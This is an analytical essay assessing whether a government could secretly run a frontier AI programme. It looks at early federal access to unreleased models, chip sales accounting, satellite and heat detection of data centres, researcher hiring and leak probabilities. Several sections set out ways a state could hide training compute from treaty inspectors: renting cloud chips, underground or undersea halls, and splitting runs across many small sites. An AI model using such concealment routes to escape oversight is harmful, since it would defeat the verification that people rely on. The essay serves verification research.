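Until the middle of 2026, officials saw unreleased models under voluntary agreements with each company. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order to make this access more systematic, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge, in consultation with White House officials and the Commerce Department, and gave them 60 days to do two things.

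They had to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are good enough at it to count as "covered frontier models". They also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the trusted partners who would get it next.

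That access can last for up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to *other trusted partners*, though news reports often describe it as a month before public release. Mythos Preview was with its partners for 63 days before Fable 5 came out. If the government had received it a full 30 days before the partners, it would have been 93 days ahead of the public. With the 90 days in the rejected May draft, its lead would have been 153 days, or about five months. Some industry officials had wanted only 14 days, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

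The order expressly rules out a compulsory licence for new models, but companies have no say in whether the NSA assesses their models. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that a developer can neither see nor contest the secret test that puts its model in the covered category (Breaking Defense, 2026). The developer can only decline to hand the model over. A company that uses a model in-house and has no plans to release it may not have to offer it at all, a loophole the America First Policy Institute wants to close.

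The agencies finished the framework in August, and the White House presented it to a few companies without publishing it. It seems to cover closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, according to Nolan's sources and other reports, though officials had not defined "state-of-the-art" or the risk. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to be exempt. Companies are expected to submit models that are almost ready to launch, and the government will hold them in secure facilities and log who uses them.

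Critics from different camps objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stricter rules, said the framework can't protect the public if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute feared a de facto licensing system. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

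It is also unclear how much the government has used the framework. In August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said, "We want access to all the models", but he didn't say whether any company had supplied an unreleased one. As with the Pentagon's purchases, his wish is mild evidence that the NSA doesn't have a superior model of its own.

Outsiders have lost one way of checking what officials see. The Commerce Department's testing centre has stopped publishing its findings, and its staff have been asked to report informally to the White House, according to former officials quoted in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The silence might be a sign of secret AI, but the centre's budget of only $10 million a year, its lack of a permanent director and the White House's obvious political interest in what it publishes could also explain it.

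### The directive that cost the NSA its access

On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it could no longer provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to foreigners, including those on its own staff, or to anyone outside the United States. Officials had learned that users could get around the safeguards, and they worried about Chinese and Russian military intelligence. Because the two products are the same model, anyone who defeats the classifiers on Fable 5 gets at least some of the abilities of Mythos 5.

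Anthropic said that the concern didn't justify the order, and complied by switching both models off for every customer.

Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some NSA analysts were told they would lose access to Mythos 5, although the agency might be able to keep using earlier versions under older agreements. The NSA's authority to use Mythos for testing networks came from Anthropic's Project Glasswing. That gave the agency a weaker position than the Pentagon had with Claude Gov, which Anthropic could not switch off once it was installed.

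The Commerce Department let selected partners use Mythos 5 and Fable 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later. The controls had named only those two products. Anthropic had reportedly finished training a successor to Mythos by late June, and as far as anyone outside knows, its staff were free to use it. For those two weeks in June, parts of the NSA were at least two models behind Anthropic's engineers.

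Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, both only to vetted organisations. Its description of Mythos 5.2 mentions the company's own checks on customers but no government approval.

### Is this a separate track?

Anthropic and OpenAI decided to train Mythos and Astra, paid for them, used them first and chose most of the people who could use them next. Early government access to these models therefore does not amount to a separate government AI program. Nothing in the public record suggests that either project was "US government-led" in the sense the forecasters used in 2025.

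The June directive shows that the US government can lengthen the gap between the models a company has and those the public can use. It kept Fable 5 off the market for 18 days. If officials delayed releases for a year but kept using the models, they would be a year ahead of the American public without buying chips or hiring researchers. A search for secret data centres would miss this, because the chips would be in the company's known buildings.

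To maintain such a lead, the company would have to give up a year's sales of its best product, and its investors and customers would want to know why. Developers in other countries would also keep improving their models. Nolan notes that the open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are already uncomfortably close to the American frontier, and the US government can't delay those.

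The first warning would probably be a change in the law, such as a new order that dropped the ban on compulsory licences. Officials could still press a company to delay a release without a change in the law, so the dates of first government access and public release are worth recording for every major model. Based on Mythos, we would expect a gap of two or three months. A gap of more than six months for two major models in a row would be hard to explain by ordinary testing, unless the company gave a convincing reason.

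It would matter even more if the government kept a model that it had stopped everyone else from using. In June the NSA lost access along with the public, so the directive gave it no lead. But under the August framework, according to Nolan, who cites Axios, companies would have to limit their own employees' access to a model during the 30-day review. For up to a month, officials would have a model that many of the people who built it couldn't use.

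The clearest sign of a separate government track would be government control over the next model. An agency that had a model's weights and the engineers to train it further could keep improving it after the company withdrew. If officials also decided what the company trained next, the work would be a state project, even if it took place in Anthropic's or OpenAI's buildings.

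## Counting chips, data centres and electricity

A government can classify a model, the methods behind it and the names of the people who trained it, but the hardware is harder to hide. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, most of them publish accounts, and the chips need large buildings and a lot of electricity. An outsider can therefore estimate how many chips a secret programme would need, check whether that many could be missing from the public accounts, and look for sites that could house them.

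### How large the programme would have to be

xAI's Grok 4, with its 5 × 10²⁶ operations of training, is a convenient yardstick, because Epoch AI had published no higher estimate for any model by September 2025. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. Suppose that the chips average 40% of that speed, as in the calculation for Lux and El Capitan, over a run of 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds.

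- One chip performs 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶ operations during the run, or about 3.46 × 10²¹.
- The run needs 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so it takes about 145,000 chips.
- At 130 megawatts (MW) per 100,000 chips, they draw about 190 MW, enough for roughly 150,000 American homes.

The power figure could easily be off by 15%. Epoch AI calculated from the filings of the cloud company CoreWeave that each H100 and the equipment around it used 1,472 watts, which would make the total 213 MW before cooling. Newer chips do more work per watt, and the total would fall to about 160 MW with the efficiency of OpenAI's mix of chips at the end of 2025. A programme could also use half the chips and run for 200 days, though its rivals would have advanced by the time it finished.

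A training run ten times larger than Grok 4's would take 1.45 million H100s and 1.9 gigawatts (GW), as much power as all of OpenAI's data centres could draw at the end of 2025. That size is plausible. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the computation used to train the largest language models grows four- to fivefold each year, although it has little data on closed models after early 2025. If that growth continued, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use seven to ten times as much computation as Grok 4. Anyone who says that the government is ahead of the companies now is therefore claiming a run closer to the tenfold size than to Grok 4's.

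A state that only wanted to catch up would need much less computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a programme might equal Grok 4 with about 30,000 H100s by the end of 2026. Counting chips is nearly useless for testing whether a state has secretly built a model at that level.

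Staying ahead takes many more chips than a single training run, because developers also need them for experiments and for running the finished model. OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs. By the end of 2025, the company was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents (H100e), with a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A training run the size of Grok 4's would have occupied about a twelfth of that capacity.

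OpenAI used roughly half its computing power in 2025 to serve about a billion users, which a secret programme wouldn't have to do. Matching the half used for research would still have taken about 870,000 H100e. The programme would also have to grow quickly to keep up, since OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025.

| Programme | H100e | Power |
|---|---|---|
| One run of Grok 4's size | 145,000 | 190 MW |
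| One run ten times larger | 1.45 million | 1.9 GW |
| Matching OpenAI's research at the end of 2025 | 870,000 | 0.95 GW |
| Matching it at the end of 2026, if OpenAI quadrupled again | 3.5 million | 2.5–3 GW |

A government could conceivably run a smaller programme. xAI, now part of SpaceX, had about 615,000 H100e for research and customers combined at the end of 2025, and it had produced Grok 4 by then. But xAI was trying to catch up with OpenAI, and a state would struggle to gain a long lead over every company with fewer chips than xAI, the smallest of the five leading developers.

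### Where the world's chips went

Nvidia and other chipmakers don't publish lists of their customers, so Epoch estimates how many AI chips they have sold by dividing their AI chip revenue by estimates of the average price. It then checks the result against figures disclosed by companies or analysts. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents. Between 12 million and 16 million of these were running, depending on whether buyers took six months or three to install them.

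Working out who owns the chips takes more guesswork. Nvidia has told investors that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts have estimated how that half divides, and Epoch compares their estimates with what each customer spent on buildings and equipment, and sometimes adjusts them. For example, analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Meta would have spent a smaller part of its investment budget on Nvidia chips than the year before, even though it was rushing to expand into AI. Epoch therefore raised its estimate for 2025 to about 13%.

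The method seems to work reasonably well where it can be checked. Epoch estimated CoreWeave's stock of chips mostly from the electrical capacity the company reports. At typical rental prices, those chips should have brought in about $4.93 billion in revenue in 2025, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion.

By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025. CoreWeave and xAI bring the amount with a named owner to about 15.7 million H100e out of 20.2 million. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to Chinese customers as a group, which leaves 3.36 million with other owners. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use Epoch's totals to examine how well the parties to a treaty could track AI hardware. They call the units chips, but the numbers match Epoch's H100-equivalents.

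Those 3.36 million are an upper limit on unallocated compute, meaning AI chips that makers have sold but outsiders can't trace to a named owner or user. Most of them probably have ordinary owners. Dozens of smaller cloud companies own a large share. Nvidia earned 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025 from what it calls "sovereign AI", mainly privately owned national projects outside the United States. Tesla has said it had 120,000 H100e. But Epoch has no full breakdown, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that anywhere from hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

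A training run the size of Grok 4's would need 0.7% of all the chips sold, or about 4% of those held by the other owners. The uncertainty range for OpenAI alone is more than 900,000 H100e wide, over six times what the run would need. Accounts this rough can't rule out one secret run, so finding nothing suspicious in them is very weak evidence against one, and even a likelihood ratio of 0.95 would probably overstate it.

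But a programme that kept pace with the leading companies would have needed 870,000 H100e at the end of 2025, about a quarter of everything the other owners held. CoreWeave, the sixth-largest known owner of Nvidia chips, had about 852,000, including some for which a building was not yet ready. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 companies of its kind in the United States and Europe combined. The secret programme would therefore have been about as large as CoreWeave without anyone in the business noticing. To keep up through 2026, it would have to reach 3.5 million H100e, more than all the other owners together had at the start of the year, while competing with known customers for the same chips.

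If the state owned the chips, a gap of that size would probably show in the accounts. It could still be hidden, because Epoch's estimates for the big buyers have wide margins and a cloud company might have bought chips on an agency's behalf. A likelihood ratio of about 0.4 seems fair for a state-owned fleet of this size, but it should be close to 1 if the agency rents.

Epoch counts chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei, so it would miss a chip designed for a government agency. But the agency would still have to get the chip manufactured. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could currently build a factory for frontier AI chips in secret. A secret order at TSMC is more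 plausible, but it would have to be very large and would take up production capacity that Nvidia and others want.

### How many chips can go missing

Smuggling to China gives some idea of what these accounts can miss. The United States has restricted exports of the best AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

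Epoch estimated that figure in two ways. It first added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, which came to about 282,000 H100e. It discounted this total for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, then scaled it up for undetected cases, assuming that between 10% and 80% of smuggling comes to light, and got a median of 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of dealers that reporters had found in the Chinese resale market by the number of chips each might sell, and got 700,000. The first estimate depends most on the detection rate, which is largely a guess based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

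Even the low end of the range is twice the number of chips in the Grok 4 calculation. So enough chips for a frontier training run can leave the legitimate market without showing up in company accounts.

However, the biggest alleged schemes became public, and two of them account for nearly nine-tenths of the 282,000. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's inventory of its sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, though nobody has proved it. Nvidia also inspects some large installations, and one broker's $120 million order was big enough to require a visit.

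It is hard to say whether a secret American programme would have an easier time than the smugglers. It would break no export law, prosecutors would have no reason to pursue it, and Nvidia might cooperate. But a frontier programme has to bring an enormous number of chips under one management and connect them, whereas the smugglers sold to many customers in lots of dozens to thousands of chips. The smuggling estimates are therefore better evidence on whether chips can disappear than on whether somebody can assemble them into a secret supercomputer.

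### Finding the buildings

Satellite images show the equipment that keeps chips running, though not the chips themselves. Analysts need images in which each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

| What is visible | What an analyst can infer | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A very large hall with a flat, pale roof | Space for servers | Warehouses look similar |
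| A substation | Roughly how much grid power the site can take | It may serve a neighbour, or be indoors |
| Gas turbines with round exhaust stacks | The site makes its own electricity | The power plant may be somewhere else |
| Cooling towers and chillers with rows of fans | How much heat the site must remove, and so how much power it uses | Some designs have no clear cooling equipment outside |
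| Foundations and floors under construction | Where the rows of servers will go | The roof soon covers them |

The cooling equipment is especially useful because nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. Epoch counts the towers and chillers, estimates how much heat they could remove, and uses that to estimate the site's power. For xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, this gave a wide range, about 200 to 500 MW, which included the published capacity of 300 MW. Some of the uncertainty is unavoidable because nobody can tell from a photograph how fast the fans are turning.

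Local records narrow the range. The Memphis utility published a picture of Colossus marking an existing 8 MW substation and the site of a future 150 MW one. Analysts later saw a third substation about as big as the second and guessed that it would also supply 150 MW, which the utility's announcements confirmed. Permits can be equally informative when a company doesn't follow them. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, although xAI had been offered permits for only 15.

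Companies' own announcements are less dependable. In April 2025 the developer of a 100 MW data centre at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, said its steel structures were complete. Pictures from that month show unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Because announcements can be months ahead of construction, even for a building the company is publicising, an announced opening date is poor evidence of how many chips are working there.

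An observer who doesn't know where to look is much worse off. Koopmanschap and Barten cite research that satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100e. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can find even very large data centres without knowing their location, because the buildings look too generic. These claims are partly compatible, since a 190 MW site would certainly appear in a good image, but someone would still have to spot it among thousands of images and recognise what it is. An intelligence agency might manage this by searching a whole country systematically, but a volunteer probably wouldn't, because each recent high-resolution image costs hundreds of dollars or more.

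Epoch has so far located sites that hold only 15% of the world's AI computing power, because it has concentrated on the largest ones. The other 85%, about 17 million H100 equivalents, is enough for more than 100 simultaneous training runs the size of Grok 4's. Most ordinary sites are missing from Epoch's map, so failing to find a secret site there is almost no evidence against its existence.

Heat may eventually make concealed data centres easier to find. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider infrared images particularly promising for this because computing produces a lot of heat that is difficult to mask. In March 2026 SatVu launched a second heat-sensing satellite, which can distinguish features about 3.5 metres across. That should be enough to show which buildings and substations are warm. Other industrial sites, such as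 steelworks, are also warm, so an analyst would still need other evidence to identify a data centre.

### Places to hide

An agency could probably hide its AI computing best by renting chips from a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon. The agency wouldn't appear in any list of chip owners, and the data centre would have a known owner, ordinary permits and an obvious commercial purpose. Information about who uses chips is much patchier than information about who owns them. Epoch's median estimates for the five leading developers add up to about 6.1 million H100e in use at the end of 2025. Between 12 and 16 million were running in total, which leaves 6 to 10 million for other uses. Epoch suggests these include weaker developers, open-weight models, scientific work and the systems that choose what people see on social media, but it doesn't attempt a full breakdown.

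A secret tenant with 870,000 H100e would have been using between 9% and 15% of that remainder. The cloud company and quite a few of its engineers would know, but satellite images would not reveal it. Very large rentals often become public. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100e, and the deal was soon widely known. But neither company had much reason to keep it quiet, so the deal is weak evidence of what a cloud company would do for an intelligence agency.

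Known military and laboratory sites already have guards and fences, and nobody is surprised when officials refuse to discuss them, but their size limits what they could train. The national laboratories' existing machines are too small or too busy to keep up with the companies. The NSA's data centre in Utah, which opened in about 2014, reportedly has a capacity of around 65 MW. If the agency filled it with H100s, it would have room for about 50,000, and a training run of Grok 4's size would take most of a year. Expanding such a site to several hundred megawatts would require new substations and cooling equipment. Outsiders know which sites to photograph, so looking for this construction is a better test than searching the whole country.

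An underground hall would hide the servers from satellites, but the state would still have to get rid of their heat. Wasil and colleagues suggest that it could pump the heat into a large body of water. This is feasible, but carrying away 190 MW with water that warms by 10°C would take about 4.5 cubic metres per second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in nine minutes. Workers would also have to dig the hall and remove the rock.

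Putting the whole data centre under the sea solves the cooling problem but makes hands-on maintenance extremely difficult, and large training runs currently need a lot of it, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026). Such a project is easiest to detect during construction, because few factories make the pressure vessels, and ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions. Once the site is running, heat would probably reveal it only in very shallow or calm water. Sound might be more useful, if inspectors had the right to listen for it.

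A site with its own generators avoids a suspicious grid connection. But gas turbines are easy to see, as xAI found, and they need a pipeline. A state could instead put the data centre inside a power station, where heavy cables and cooling towers look normal. Scher and Thiergart also mention the US Navy's reactors, of which there are at least 100, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. They think it would be difficult but feasible for a state to set up hundreds of megawatts secretly. However, most of the Navy's reactors are inside ships and submarines that it needs for other work, so the number available must be far smaller.

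Visible power lines would be a useful clue if the site did use the grid. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that even public satellite pictures show the lines feeding aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use comparable amounts of power. The public usually can't get records of how much electricity a particular customer used. Wasil and colleagues imagine governments obtaining such data by espionage.

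The most effective way to hide a large training run from satellites is to spread it over many sites. Google has already trained Gemini models across several data centres. Scher and Thiergart describe a run on 100,000 H100s divided among 20 sites of 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and could fit into an ordinary commercial data centre. They suppose that the split might make training 30% more expensive, which a determined state could afford. On the same assumptions, a run the size of Grok 4's would need about 38 sites, and one ten times larger would need nearly 380.

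Each of those sites would be below 10 MW, the level under which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite detection to become unreliable. But the sites would all need staff, guards and fast connections to one another. The method may also work less well than its supporters expect. In 2024 most of the evidence came from small experiments, and Scher and Thiergart were unsure how far the method would go.

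Splitting the sites into smaller ones doesn't reduce the number of chips and may increase it, so Scher and Thiergart recommend that governments track chips from the factory and treat the search for secret data centres as a supplement. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly expect inspectors to be able to follow new chips and supervise declared sites even when the amounts are small, but think that finding chips that are already hidden becomes impossible as the sites shrink.

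### Tests that need inspectors or spies

These researchers are mainly interested in how governments could check one another under a treaty, and many of their methods are unavailable to the public. Of the ten that Wasil and colleagues describe, three require a country to let inspectors in and two require special features in the chips. A government could use the other five without the country's permission, but some of those, such as tracking bank transactions and monitoring electricity grids, are also out of the public's reach.

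*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, classes satellite pictures and open sources only as supplements to its six main layers of checks, because they cover too little or because a state could get around them. The main layers rely on the chips themselves, devices attached to them, national intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with staff. The researchers still see some value in the supplements because they make evasion more awkward. For example, a state that hides a data centre underwater to avoid satellites may have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one, and that company's employees might reveal it.

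The biggest practical difference is access to sales records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that its inspectors obtain several years of these records from chipmakers and distributors. Nvidia could presumably quickly answer some questions that Epoch can only investigate through earnings calls and analysts' estimates. Nobody outside the company can make it answer, and it probably couldn't disclose any sales to a classified programme.

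Treaty researchers also face a harder problem than someone assessing a rumour does. They want to be confident that a state with a strong motive and a large budget isn't cheating, so they call a method inadequate if it leaves even one workable way to hide. Someone assessing a rumour only has to judge how likely it is that a programme took every step needed to stay hidden, and took them years ago, before many people outside the industry were looking for AI data centres.

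Nobody has publicly reported finding a gigawatt-scale AI site in the United States without a known owner. For a state-owned programme that keeps pace with the companies, a likelihood ratio of 0.5 seems reasonable for this lack of reports. Multiplying it by the 0.4 from the chip accounts would give 0.2 if the two were independent, but a cloud company that both bought and hosted the chips would defeat both tests, so about 0.3 is fairer. If the programme rents its chips, or has made only one run of Grok 4's size, the combined ratio should be 0.9 or higher.

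Someone who suspects a particular site can learn more from old satellite images, which are often free. A large data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, so a site that was training a frontier model in December 2026 was probably under construction at some point in 2024 or 2025. At Ajman, a free image taken the day before the developer announced the project showed the outline of the site and the beginnings of a road, even though each pixel was ten metres wide.

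## Researchers, staff and leaks

An agency that rented chips could stay out of the hardware accounts, but it would still need people to design and maintain the training runs. Few people can do this work, and they have former colleagues and publication records, so others might notice if they disappeared from the field. One of them might also reveal the secret programme, perhaps because of a grievance.

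### How many people it would take

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could catch researchers who defied an international ban. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of how many people are relevant to frontier development. Counting only technical staff at the leading companies gives thousands, while counting every software engineer and chip company employee gives tens of millions.

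A single AI programme needs only a small fraction of the field's specialists. DeepSeek listed about 200 authors on its 2024 paper on the V3 model, and Meta listed more than 500 on its Llama 3 paper. Some of those people worked on the model only part-time, but the lists also leave out electricians, guards and administrators. A state that wanted to stay ahead of every company would probably need several hundred specialists.

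A much smaller group could still make discoveries. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop, and he knows of no way to detect every cluster of that size. But engineers report that many ideas work in small experiments and then fail in large ones, so the group would eventually need a large cluster and people who know how to run it.

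### Hiring them

Few AI specialists go to work for the US government. According to Stanford University's AI Index, about 71% of people who finished AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2022 took jobs in industry, 20% stayed in academia and roughly 1% went into government. A secret programme would mostly recruit experienced staff rather than new graduates, so these figures are better evidence of the government's usual appeal as an employer than of hidden hiring.

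Pay is one reason to doubt that a government could recruit several hundred researchers for a secret AI program. The ordinary federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, whereas Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Contractors and national laboratories can pay more than the federal scale. Some researchers would accept less out of patriotism or because they are already rich, but it is harder to believe that several hundred would.

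Security clearances shrink the pool of researchers further. The United States normally clears only its own citizens, and the checks can take months or years. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) reports that, by one count, nearly half of the top AI researchers come from China. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a research institute, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would join a start-up rather than live in rural North Dakota.

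Conditions on a secret project might not have to be harsh for most staff. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on protecting AI models from theft, pointed out that most of the work in a laboratory doesn't require direct access to the weights. Only small groups would need to work in the most isolated rooms. The others could live fairly normally, and many might not know the project's overall purpose.

Job advertisements are a weak clue. Agencies and contractors constantly advertise for machine-learning engineers with top-secret clearances, and most of those engineers will install, adapt or test models. An advertisement requiring experience of pre-training on tens of thousands of chips would be stronger evidence, since an agency that only fine-tunes company models doesn't need that experience. Several such advertisements for the same town would be stronger still. But a secret programme would probably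 recruit by private invitation, so finding no such advertisements is only weak evidence against one.

Researchers could also do secret work without leaving their jobs. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time reserve officers, including OpenAI's chief product officer and its former head of research. The Army announced this, and nothing suggests that they were training models for it. But outsiders watching for departures would miss a similar arrangement made in secret.

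### What silence looks like now

Flerov's method of watching for missing papers works less well now that AI companies keep so much of their research secret. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, design and training method. A researcher who stops publishing today has most likely joined a company that keeps its work from competitors.

Even a famous researcher can go quiet for ordinary reasons. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in May 2024 and soon announced a company called Safe Superintelligence. It raised $1 billion within months, with about ten employees, and published almost nothing in its first year. If he hadn't announced the company, people might have suspected that he had taken a secret government job.

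Counting missing authors wouldn't work well either. Suppose that there are 20,000 relevant researchers and that 5% of them stop publishing each year because they change jobs, retire or start companies. That makes 1,000 people. A secret programme that recruited 300 over two years would add 150 a year, which an observer could easily mistake for normal variation. (The numbers are invented, but the real ones would have to be very different to make the test sensitive.)

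A cluster of departures would be stronger evidence, for example if a dozen people who had run very large training jobs left several companies within a few months, named no new employer and moved to the same area. People at secretive companies still leave some traces, such as credits in a model's documentation, patents, conference visits and posts about job openings. Someone whose traces all stop at once is more unusual than someone who only stops publishing papers.

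Nobody has publicly identified a cluster like that, although journalists and recruiters follow the moves of leading researchers closely. A likelihood ratio of about 0.7 seems fair for a state programme that hired hundreds of specialists away from the companies. It should be close to 1 if the specialists stayed on a company's payroll or the programme gave them convincing cover jobs.

The test will probably become less reliable over time. Scher expects AI systems to do a growing share of AI research, perhaps eventually all of it, and software is much easier to copy and hide than a few hundred engineers.

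### "Someone would have talked"

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to put numbers on this popular objection. He assumed that everyone who knows a secret has the same small chance, *p*, of exposing it in any given year, whether deliberately or by accident, and that one leak is enough. If *N* people know, the chance that they all keep quiet for a year is (1 − *p*)^*N*. For a constant number of people, he gave the chance of exposure within *t* years as:

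1 − exp(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*))

The result then depends on *p*. Grimes estimated it from three secrets that had come out, assuming that each had a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Secret | People counted | Years | *p* per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the NSA's internet surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00000409 |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00000420 |
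| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

For PRISM, a 50% chance of exposure in six years means that 6 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^30,000) equals 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. So (1 − *p*)^30,000 is about 0.884, and *p* is about four in a million. Grimes used this value, the lowest of his estimates, for his main results to be generous to conspirators.

With that value, the chance that 5,000 people all keep quiet for a year is 98.0%, and the formula gives a 10% chance of exposure over five years. AI Frontiers puts the Manhattan Project at 129,000 people at its peak. For a group that size, the chance that everyone keeps quiet for a year falls to 59%, and the formula gives a 71% chance of exposure within three years.

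The 71% is slightly too low even on Grimes's own assumptions. His formula uses the yearly chance of at least one leak as if it were the average number of leaks per year, which ignores the possibility of more than one leak in a year. If each year has a 59% chance of no leak, the chance of three such years in a row is 0.59³, or about 21%, so the chance of exposure is about 79%. The difference is negligible for 5,000 people.

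The Manhattan Project stayed secret from the public until August 1945, which isn't very surprising if it had a 21% chance of doing so. But the inputs to this estimate are uncertain. Most of the workers didn't know they were making a bomb, so *N* should be far below 129,000. The secret also leaked to Moscow, so the answer depends on whether a leak to a foreign government counts.

### What critics found wrong with the model

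Readers found a mathematical error within days of publication. Grimes had also applied his formula to groups that shrink as their members die, and his graphs showed the chance that a secret had already come out rising and then falling, which is impossible because an exposed secret can't become secret again. A commenter called nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, compared this to dead patients coming back to life. In *Correction* (2016), Grimes replaced the formula with one that adds up the changing risk over the years. The calculations above assume a constant number of people, so the error doesn't affect them.

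The estimates of *p* are a more serious problem. Another commenter, Martin Robbins, objected that three examples can't establish a general value, especially when one result is more than 50 times the others. The journal's handling editor replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. That is a fair defence of using the model to attack enormous conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing. It doesn't help much with a programme of 500 people, where the choice of *p* decides the answer:

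| People who know | Years | Chance of exposure with PRISM's *p* | With the FBI laboratory's *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3 | 0.6% | 29% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 10% | 97% |
| 129,000 | 3 | 71% | 95% |

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, adds that we can't learn how often secrets come out by looking only at the ones that did. Grimes accepted that this could make his *p* too high, but thought his other choices more than offset it. The largest was to count whole organisations. His figure of 30,000 for PRISM was the NSA's entire staff, most of whom presumably knew nothing about the programme. If only 1,000 knew, *p* would be 30 times higher, and a secret shared by 500 people would have a 16% chance of exposure in three years instead of 0.6%. Grimes's *p* is therefore unsuitable for estimates that count only the insiders of a secret AI programme.

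Hagen also doubts that the three cases have much in common. Researchers published the Tuskegee results in medical journals, where anyone who looked could find the evidence, whereas Edward Snowden took extraordinary risks to reveal PRISM. Hagen cites the philosopher M Dentith, who notes that all three whistleblowers were worried colleagues who found out about the wrongdoing rather than taking part in it. For an AI programme, that suggests counting the people who might stumble on it, such as cloud engineers and auditors, as well as those who work on it.

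Grimes restated his model in 2021 in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, where he describes the process as "memoryless", meaning that nothing that happened in earlier years changes the risk. But real employees may become bolder after a colleague speaks out or after a change of government.

Whether people leak also depends on their motives. All three of Grimes's cases involved conduct that troubled somebody's conscience. A lawful programme to build a better model might trouble nobody, which would make *p* lower. But people from AI companies have objected to military work before. In 2018 the news site Gizmodo revealed that Google was helping the Pentagon to analyse drone footage under Project Maven, after Google's staff had argued about the work. About 4,000 employees signed a protest letter, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

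### Why a small programme can escape the argument

Ross calculates in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that Grimes's method gives a secret shared by 100 people only about a 4% chance of exposure in 100 years. The chance would take about 7,300 years to reach 95%. These numbers are hard to take seriously as predictions, but they show that the method can't be used to rule out a secret kept by a small group.

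A secret AI programme may also not need to stay secret for long. Hagen repeats the philosopher David Coady's point that a conspiracy can succeed even if it is later exposed, provided it stays secret for long enough. An agency that wants to be six months ahead of the companies for one operation needs to keep its secret for much less time than people faking a moon landing would.

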